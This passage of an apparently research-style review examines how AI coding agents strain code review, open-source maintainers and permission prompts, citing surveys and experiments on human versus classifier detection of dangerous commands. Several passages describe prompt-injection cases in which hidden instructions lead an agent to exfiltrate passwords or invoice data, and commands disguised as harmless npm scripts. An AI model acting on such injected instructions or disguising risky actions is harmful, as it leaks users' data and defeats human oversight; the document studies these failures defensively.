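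Policy probably accounts for much of the rest. Having an AI reviewer can't be enough to explain thinner human review, because most of Chen and Stratton's firms have one too. It matters more whether the AI's approval can replace a person's. Late in the study period, the mandate company began sending PRs through AI review and automatic approval. It had also set a target for merged PRs but none for review, so engineers got no credit by the official measure for reviewing a colleague's code. By contrast, an engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that another firm began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. A rule like that would make review slower and, if the senior engineers read the code, more thorough.

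The Harvard results may also be too encouraging because, as Woodruff points out, companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. An average over 655 firms can hide a minority where review collapsed. It would help to compare the share of PRs with a human comment at each firm with the growth in its PR volume. If the share falls steadily as volume rises, the mandate company is an early example of where others are heading, but if it falls only where firms allow automatic approval, thinner review is a choice that managers can reverse.

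The evidence so far better supports the view that agents slow review down almost everywhere, and that whether review also becomes less thorough depends on how much code arrives and what the company allows. The evidence that people are reading more carefully is weaker because it comes mainly from averages, which can rise even when most pull requests get less attention.

### Faults that reverts and bug reports miss

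If thinner review were letting a lot of bad code through, developers would probably have to undo or repair some of it later. At the mandate company, reverts (PRs that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all PRs. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written PR, developers opened more bug fixes in the same project, but new features increased by about the same amount. Together with the flat bug reports at Chen and Stratton's firms, this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim.

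A steady share can still mean more faults in total, and customers are affected by the number of faults, not the percentage. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use, more slowly than PRs as a whole (1.8-fold). Reverts may also have become a less useful signal, because a developer has less reason to undo a change when an agent can write a repair in ten minutes. Bug-fix PRs per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features or maintenance work. Some of those fixes may deal with old bugs that nobody had time for, and AI tools write clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count. He and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the fixes repaired faults in new AI-written code.

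Counts also treat all faults alike, so a misspelt button label and a day-long outage might each add one bug report and one revert. Neither study has data on outages, so a company with fewer small bugs but one disastrous failure could look better by these measures than before. The interviewed engineer's account of outages is a single anecdote from 21 interviews, but it describes the kind of harm that neither dataset would show.

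Security flaws are even easier to miss, because software with a security flaw often works normally for ordinary users. If the shop's password-reset tokens never expire, customers who forget their passwords can still get back into their accounts. Nobody files a bug report or reverts the change, so the flaw stays out of the statistics until someone uses an old reset email to break into an account. Reviewers seldom commented on security even before agents, so they could stop catching such flaws without visibly changing any of these totals.

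The loss of understanding would take the longest to appear. Between 2024 and 2026, the mandate company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million, while its median reviewer still commented on about three PRs a month. If Scott Logic is right that rubber-stamping erodes a team's knowledge of its code, fewer people at the company will be able to judge later changes. Neither study tested whether reviewers could explain what they had approved.

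## What does the extra load do to the people who review?

Reviewers who suddenly get twice as many PRs, as people at the mandate company did, might become fatigued or burned out. Fatigue passes with rest, so a tired reviewer needs fewer PRs that day. Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion, detachment from one's work and reduced effectiveness, and a free weekend doesn't cure it. Burned-out reviewers may come to dread the job, stop caring whether the code is right, or leave.

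Questions about burnout therefore have to cover more than a single day. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asks in its *Survey Questions* how far people have felt burned out, cynical about their work or ineffective in it over the last three months. Most studies that ask reviewers about AI-written code measure fatigue instead, and most burnout studies are not about review.

### Reviewers at one large company

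The most detailed evidence comes from Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers at one company, most of whom they chose for heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on code, and got 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review, compared with about three hours at Google a decade earlier.

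Of the 322 who made the before-and-after comparison, 56% felt more mentally drained by code review and 24% disagreed, while 53% had less patience and focus for it and 19% disagreed. These answers describe fatigue from one activity, and someone could find review draining but still like the job and do it well.

The researchers also asked how often particular problems came up compared with before. Each question had between 242 and 317 answers, and the remaining respondents saw no change.

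| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The PR was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| A poorly explained PR took extra time to understand | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The PR lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
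| The author's changes did not address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across PRs | 24% | 32% |
| The PR description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The answers about thoroughness are probably the most important. 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. They had little reason to exaggerate this to their own employer's researchers, so the true figure may be higher.

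Some pressure for speed comes from authors who want to start their next change. One interviewee said of these authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Some also comes from managers, and another interviewee mentioned an expectation of merging three PRs a week.

Authors who can't explain their own changes also make review more tiring. If a reviewer asks why the shop's password-reset link works twice, the author may paste the question into the agent and send back whatever it produces. The reviewer is then directing the agent through someone else. One interviewee described working this way at length, but the agent still failed.

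Reviewers can also rely less on a colleague's track record. They used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely, but that colleague may not have read the code before submitting it. One developer now reviews every PR as closely as an intern's.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, found something similar when they asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human and AI-written PRs. 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written PR, compared with 29% for a human one. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written PRs. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written PR and 19% a human one. But at the mandate company, people approved about half of all PRs without a comment, so the survey answers may describe how people review when they have time.

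Review has also become less rewarding for people who used it to teach. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. If a senior engineer explains why reset tokens need an expiry time and the author passes the comment to an agent, the agent fixes the code but the author may learn nothing. A senior interviewee described being "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Respondents were split on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

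### What has improved

The same respondents said PR descriptions have improved a good deal. They also saw fewer repeated mistakes and fewer revisions that ignored their comments. Slightly more of them reported a decrease in disrespect for their time than reported an increase. This makes sense if agents write a description for every PR and work through every review comment. Descriptions can improve even when authors understand their code less, because an agent may have written both the code and the description.

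The interviewees disagreed with the survey results on several of these points. They complained of mistakes that came back a month later and of authors who handled comments badly. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because the interviewees were senior people with heavy review loads, some of whom worked on old code that AI handles poorly. If so, the survey averages understate how hard things have become for the people who review the most.

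Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and 6% finished the survey. Drained reviewers may have been more eager to complain or too busy to reply, so the bias could go either way. All respondents worked for one employer with plentiful access to AI, and the comparisons depend on their memory of how review used to feel. The overall direction of the results is more trustworthy than any single percentage, particularly for large PRs and pressure to go faster, where people reporting an increase outnumbered those reporting a decrease by more than three to one.

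### Help from AI, and from authors

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review. Of those who judged its effect, 78% thought it made their reviews better and 68% thought it made them faster. But none of the survey's four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

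The tools may still help. A developer with ten PRs a week may not bother with AI, while one with forty may use it to get through them in half the time and still fall behind. The survey compares these two developers with each other, so it can't show how the second would have managed without AI. But even with adoption this high, 56% of respondents said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier, so the tools haven't been enough to offset the extra load.

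Newman and colleagues also asked which other strategies had helped most. Respondents could name two:

- 27% chose having authors review their own work before submitting it.
- 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended.
- 19% chose writing down knowledge about the codebase that had previously been in people's heads.
- 16% chose having management encourage or reward review.
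- 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review.

The first two put more of the work on authors. Reviewers would naturally like that, but it also makes sense, because an author can often answer in a minute a question that would take a reviewer half an hour.

Common strategies have an advantage in this ranking because few people can recommend something they have never seen. Only 12% had come across review training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but 10% put them in their top two, so most people who had seen them seem to have rated them highly. Meetings or messages about review culture were more common, at 22%, but only 3% put those in their top two. These figures don't establish that any strategy catches more bugs or leaves reviewers less tired.

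### Fatigue from supervising AI

People outside software development now spend their days checking AI output too. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. The researchers use "AI brain fry" to mean acute mental fatigue from overseeing more AI than a person can handle. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. The figure was 18% in software engineering and development and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro.

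The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* describes the condition as "already affecting 14% of U.S. workers", which overstates the result. The 14% is a share of AI users, who were asked whether they had ever had this kind of fatigue, so anyone who had it even once would count.

The results on oversight are more relevant to code review. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of checking reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). The Work Forward adds that people with brain fry made 39% more major errors, and that 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of others. Tired reviewers probably miss more, but a survey can't easily show that supervising AI causes the errors, because people in demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and make more mistakes.

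The same study supports treating fatigue and burnout separately. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, reports that workers who used AI for routine tasks had less burnout but no less mental fatigue. An agent can make a job more bearable by taking over the dull parts, but the checking that remains is just as tiring as before.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers who use agents, 83% said agents reduced their workload and 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable. But 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Half of all respondents both said agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

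A reduction in workload may not last. Scientific American describes University of California, Berkeley, research at a US technology company where employees who used AI worked faster and took on more tasks. If developers use the time they save to run more agents, they also create more to review.

### Does it lead to burnout?

Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2025), in *From Gains to Strains*, set out to measure burnout itself among 442 developers. They used a standard theory in which burnout depends on the balance between a job's demands, such as workload and pressure, and its resources, such as autonomy and training. Their statistical model gave these results:

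- An increase of one standard deviation in job demands went with an increase of 0.40 standard deviations in burnout.
- The same increase in job resources went with a decrease of 0.36.
- A more positive view of AI went with a decrease of 0.25.

Together the three explained about 40% of the differences in burnout between developers.

The data don't establish the paper's conclusion that adopting AI heightens burnout by increasing demands. Some questions about pressure mentioned AI, such as whether appraisals depended on using it well. The quoted workload questions did not, and workload contributed more to the result than pressure did. People with too much work tend to be burned out in any trade. One of the four burnout questions was also about whether the workload was manageable, so part of the link between workload and burnout comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice. Feng and colleagues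 adapted the burnout questions from earlier research instead of using a full validated scale, and none of the questions was about code review.

Lenny's Newsletter (2026) reported that burnout among the technology workers it surveys had risen by 11 points in a year. About half of the respondents felt less sure of their value because of AI, so the rise could come as much from fear for their jobs as from long review queues.

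None of these studies used a validated scale to follow reviewers over time as their review load grew. It is reasonable to believe that reviewing AI-written code tires people more than review used to. It is plausible that it also burns them out, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Managers could most easily act on Feng and colleagues' finding about autonomy, which contributed more to the protective effect than training did. In the written answers, developers whose employers forced them to use AI so that someone could report a number were among the most bitter.

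### Maintainers who can't choose what arrives

Company reviewers are paid for their time and can complain to the colleague who sent a bad PR. Many open-source maintainers, the people who run a project and decide what goes into it, are volunteers. By default, anyone with a GitHub account can send a PR to a public project, so maintainers only see what they have to handle once it arrives.

Suppose the shop's login system uses a free library, and a stranger asks an agent to improve how the library handles expired tokens. The stranger submits the result after five minutes. The maintainer has to find out whether there was a problem, whether the change would break other sites that use the library, and whether the new tests check anything. That could take an hour, even if the maintainer rejects the change. Accepting it would give the maintainer more code to look after, though the stranger would have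 a contribution to show employers.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a PR arrives without a rationale, proper validation or someone who will take responsibility for it. Even a correct change can create this work. The practitioners surveyed did not reject AI-written PRs on principle, and their willingness to review one depended largely on whether a person had already explained it, validated it and taken responsibility for it.

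*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects maintainers' accounts from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors. One person said that rejecting AI-generated PRs took longer than writing the code. Another had enjoyed helping beginners, whose mistakes showed what they had misunderstood, but now felt like an unpaid checker of a machine's work. A third said that several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout. This last account is second-hand, and "burnout" may mean anything from exhaustion to annoyance.

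The best-documented case is cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool whose bug bounty paid outsiders to report security flaws until January 2026. By the time the bounty ended, maintainers were reading 20 to 30 reports for each valid one, up from about six.

Data from large projects show only a small increase in PRs, at least up to the end of 2025. Afroz and colleagues examined 294 popular repositories. They fitted a model to weekly activity in 2023 and 2024, projected it into 2025, and treated the difference between projected and actual activity as the effect of AI. The number of PRs was 6.8% above the projection, which is about 520 extra PRs a week across all 294 projects, or fewer than two per project. One-time contributors, the group maintainers complain about most, accounted for only about 25 of the 520.

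The merge rate for those strangers' PRs changed more than their volume did. It was 18% below the projection, at roughly 41% instead of 50%. The method attributes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025 to AI, but a drop that large fits the complaints about quality better than the small rise in volume fits the complaints about a flood of PRs. The average can also hide a few overwhelmed projects, and the data end before agents' output grew most.

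*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, 2026) counts PRs that maintainers flagged as AI slop, meaning low-quality generated work. The count rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, although agents opened far more PRs in the following months. Better models or stricter projects may have reduced the slop, or maintainers may have got tired of labelling it. Most flagged or closed PRs had no explanation from the maintainer, which suggests that maintainers were already saving effort.

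### What projects have done

The mildest response is to require contributors to disclose AI use. The Linux kernel project and LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line when they use AI, according to Treude and Baltes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Most of the 118 allowed AI, about half required disclosure, and about three-quarters required a person to be involved.

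Disclosure depends on contributors being honest, and those who send the worst PRs have the least reason to be. Raskin found that contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the flagged PRs. An honest label may tell a reviewer what to look for, but the reviewer still has just as much to read.

Other rules require more of contributors before a maintainer gets involved. The Rust project accepts code generated by language models only if the contributor discloses it and has arranged the change beforehand. The code must also be noncritical, well tested and well reviewed. Reviewers may close anything that breaks these rules "no questions asked". This last rule probably saves the most time, because they don't have to write a considered refusal to someone who may not have read the code they submitted.

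Projects can also limit how many PRs they receive. GitHub lets them cap open PRs from outsiders and exempt trusted contributors, and they can now turn PRs off altogether. The Ladybird web browser accepts code only from its own maintainers, and the Codex repository has a similar policy. Projects could triage PRs automatically, but they would need a reliable way to tell which ones deserve attention.

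Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures their projects would be likely to adopt. Of these, 73% chose stricter automated checks, 71% chose closing PRs without review if they had obvious warning signs, and 67% chose asking contributors to show that they understood their own code. Only 39% favoured requiring a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. Maintainers seem to want fewer bad PRs without having to decide who is trustworthy.

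Restrictions have a drawback that may take years to appear. In an older study that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors were about half of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2% of the commits. A project that shuts them out loses little code but may lose future maintainers, since many people start with a small fix and take on more as others come to trust them. Afroz and colleagues worry that projects will protect their current reviewers in a way that leaves nobody to replace them.

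One possible way around this is for outsiders to send the instructions they would have given an agent, which maintainers could then improve and run themselves. A maintainer would start with a paragraph instead of a thousand-line diff, but someone would still have to pay for the agent and review its code. Treude and Baltes found two such proposals, neither of which included a report of a project that had tried the idea.

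## Why do people approve permission prompts without reading them?

An agent that asks for permission usually waits until someone answers, whereas a maintainer can leave a doubtful pull request until the next day. Pressing "yes" takes a second and lets the agent continue. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in real use and found that 15 asked people to approve individual actions, so it matters whether people read what they approve.

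Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gave the rate as 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% in March to 3% by August. Users may have become more careless, or agents may have asked for fewer things worth refusing.

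### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Nearly all commands are safe, so someone who reads every prompt carefully will still approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, a developer who gets 100 prompts each workday would see a dangerous one about every five months.

Two hypothetical developers each get 10,000 prompts, one of which is dangerous. The careful developer reads them all, refuses 300 safe ones for reasons such as not wanting a particular package, and has a 90% chance of stopping the dangerous one. The careless developer reads nothing and presses "no" on 3% of prompts at random.

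| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts refused | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of stopping the dangerous prompt | 90% | 3% |
| Approval rate | 96.99% | 97.00% |

The careful developer is thirty times as likely as the other to stop the dangerous command, but their approval rates are almost identical, so the overall rate is almost useless for measuring how well people catch danger. Because the rate is below 100%, we do know that not everyone always presses "yes". People reject agents' plans far more often than permission prompts, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

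Approving prompts without reading them can be a reasonable use of time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed volunteers who approved or refused an AI assistant's requests. The median decision with an ordinary prompt took about 16 seconds, so 10,000 prompts would take about 45 hours. Someone whose agent can only damage a scratch folder would lose more by reading them all than by approving them unread, but reading them is worth the time if the agent can reach a shop's customer database.

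### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires planting a command that they ought to refuse. Anthropic published the results of such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

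Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of Claude Code's permission classifier on the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

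| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

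Every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In real use, the actual classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of acceptable actions and missed 17% of those it should have stopped. These are Anthropic's earlier figures, cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of the classifier.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

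### How far to trust the 13.6%

With this many testers, chance alone could move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. The design of the experiment is a bigger source of error.

The figure is probably too low because the testers had little to lose, since a command that wiped the disk would not have wiped their own. Research on browser warnings gives a rough idea of how much this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviewed laboratory studies of certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity. In one study, 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

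Laboratory studies had found that 55% to 80% of people clicked through certificate warnings in earlier versions of Firefox. Akhawe and Felt then measured ordinary browsing and found a rate of 33% for a similar warning. This means 67% heeded the warning in ordinary browsing, compared with 20% to 45% in the laboratory, which is about 1.5 to 3.4 times as many. If Anthropic's testers had been three times as likely to stop a dangerous command when working on their own projects, which is near the top of that range, they would have stopped about 41% of them, still less than half of the classifier's rate.

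The choice of participants could also have made the figure too low. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption on its chart. Testers who don't write code for a living might not recognise a dangerous command even if they read it. Anyone paid by the session also has a reason to hurry.

Other features of the test probably made the figure too high. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an attacker would try to make a command look routine. Every tester also met a dangerous command within one session, and most developers meet them far less often.

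Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it made the default for many users a week after publishing the results, so it had an interest in people scoring low and the classifier scoring high. It had little room to bias the count of approvals and refusals, but more room to bias the choice of commands. If it chose kinds of command that it had built the classifier to block, the classifier's 89% would be too high, though the 13.6% for people might be unaffected.

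Developers working on their own code probably stop more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, but only a very large error would reverse the ranking.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a repeated signal. People stop hearing a clock tick, and a developer who has approved fifty harmless prompts may not really see the fifty-first, because it has the same box and buttons and much the same text.

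Browser warnings are the best-studied example. Akhawe and Felt collected data on more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in May and June 2013. People clicked through between 9% and 23% of warnings about malware and phishing (sites that try to steal passwords), 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70% of Chrome's. So people don't ignore every warning, and click-through rates can differ greatly between two browsers warning of much the same problem.

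Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, while Chrome required one. Firefox also remembered the user's decision by default, but Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, so its users had more chances to get used to it. The comparison can't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of the extra clicks or differences between the two browsers' users. But Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people paid less attention when warnings were more frequent, and that technically skilled users ignored them more often. The second finding is discouraging for coding agents because their users are mostly developers. The researchers advised designers to show people fewer warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

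For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful with agents' permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this fatigue began within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

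Changing how a prompt looks each time may help a little. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and others, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated, but that the drop is smaller when the warnings' appearance changes. Even so, each prompt still takes the developer the same 16 seconds to read.

Showing fewer prompts, the more obvious remedy, doesn't always work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then saw about 11 prompts each. The group with fewer prompts approved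 67% of the prompts it saw for the seven unrequested actions, compared with 40% for the group that saw every prompt.

People may have relaxed because they felt protected by the rules they had set. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention and will give each prompt more of it if there are fewer prompts.

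### Tiredness and trust

People's attention also fades the longer they keep watch, even when they take the job seriously. Psychologists call this vigilance decline. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

Habituation and declining vigilance need different remedies. Rest restores vigilance but does little for someone who has learned over months that prompts are harmless. An unusual-looking prompt may get a habituated developer's attention but can't keep a tired one alert all afternoon. Either could explain Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who had seen more prompts had usually also been working longer.

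Part of the fall may have a cause other than fading attention. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures describe different people. Someone who never reads prompts gets through 50 of them sooner than someone who does, and may be more likely to end up in the late group. Even if fading attention caused the whole fall, it could explain only a small part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts without reading them in their ordinary work.

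Developers also answer prompts while doing something else. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as developers are when they write code in one window while an agent works in another. Deadlines have a similar effect. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

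People check less when they trust the agent, even if they are not tired. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably.

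Checking a reliable agent less often is sensible as long as its past behaviour is a good guide to its next request. After a prompt injection, it no longer is. An agent can work without error all morning, read a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it, and then request permission to send a file of passwords to a stranger. The developer, having seen only good work from the agent, trusts it most at this point.

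### When almost every prompt is safe

People are worse at finding things that are rarely there, because they stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. In an experiment reported by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, people who searched cluttered images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

People seem to heed browser warnings more when the warnings are usually right. Akhawe and Felt note that malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, and people heeded at least 77% of them. Certificate warnings often appeared on harmless websites that were badly configured, and people heeded a smaller share of them. A permission prompt gives people even less reason to expect trouble, since it appears whether or not anything seems wrong.

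People who expect danger do much better than Anthropic's testers. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. The table compares four sources and includes only the groups that decided on every prompt in the ordinary way.

| Source | Share of prompts that people should have refused | How many of those they refused |
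|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | About a third | About two-thirds |
| Hossain and colleagues | Half | 45% |

These figures can't isolate the effect of rarity, because almost everything else differed too. Yan's participants handled 18 prompts in under two and a half minutes, and some of the actions they should have refused were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. The game told players to look for threats. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were unsafe and people still approved most of them, so frequent danger isn't enough to make them refuse if the prompt doesn't reveal it.

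Because harmful requests are rare, paying attention is also seldom rewarded. In the example of 10,000 prompts, the careful developer refuses about 300, and at most one of those refusals prevents any harm. The others delay the agent or make it try another approach. A developer who learns from this experience would refuse fewer prompts.

Wu and colleagues draw on an older version of this argument, from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay *Ironies of automation*. She argued that the less often a system fails, the less practice its operators get at catching the failures that remain. But a more reliable agent can still make its user safer, even if the prompt becomes useless as a safeguard. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous request in every 1,000 and its user stops 17% of them. In 10,000 requests, about eight dangerous ones get through. If a better agent makes one dangerous request in 10,000 and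 its user stops none, only one gets through.

### Reading only the prompts that look risky

Many developers say they read permission prompts selectively, which is sensible when there are many prompts and little danger. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). But 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% looked harder at unexpected ones. Some interviewees relaxed when the agent was working inside a sandbox.

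Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. The 34% figure for people who admitted to becoming less careful may be an underestimate for the same reason.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about the risks of agents reported less careful approval than those who didn't. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

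The result gives little reason to expect that telling developers about the dangers will get them to read their prompts. But a survey can't show that knowing about the dangers makes people careless, because developers who give their agents harder jobs may both hear about more incidents and get more prompts. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look also isn't necessarily a mistake.

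Developers may have shifted some of their attention from permission prompts to watching the agent work. Anthropic's usage data show that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. A developer who sees that the agent has misunderstood the task can stop it after a minute and lose only a minute's work, but watching is little help against a command that deletes a database in half a second. Developers seem to step in mostly over misunderstandings, as 65% had done so, compared with 34% who had stepped in over a risky command.

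Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A developer who approves the same command twenty times may want the agent to run it without prompting, or may be too tired or rushed to think about it. A tool that predicts future decisions from past ones would treat both as consent and might stop prompting.

### Commands that hide their effects

Selective reading works only if dangerous prompts look dangerous. Suppose the agent building the shop's password-reset page asks to run `npm run test-reset`. The command sounds like a harmless test, but it runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under that name, and the agent may have edited that file minutes earlier. The developer would see the same prompt whether the script only tests the page or empties the customer table first.

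Players of the scalex.dev game often missed this kind of command. They missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. But they approved `npm run analyze` 65% of the time, even though the history just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players missed the game's three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

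Players also refused safe commands that looked alarming. They blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of generated files, which developers routinely clear and rebuild. These results come from a game, not a controlled study, but fatigue is an unlikely explanation because each game was short and players knew threats were coming.

Sometimes even an exact description of the action isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hostile instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because of what the assistant put in the file several steps earlier.

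The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
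| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first kind of prompt and the last, while people became only slightly more likely to refuse safe requests. This suggests that many bad approvals come from missing information rather than laziness. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals a little further, but the difference could be due to chance. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

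The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so the study can't show whether people would still carefully read a prompt that explains consequences after a month of daily use. At 33 seconds each, 10,000 of these prompts would also take about 92 hours, twice as long as with the short description. Few developers would put up with that unless their agents asked for permission much less often.

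## What happens when prompts are switched off or answered by a classifier?

Most Claude Code users have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands.

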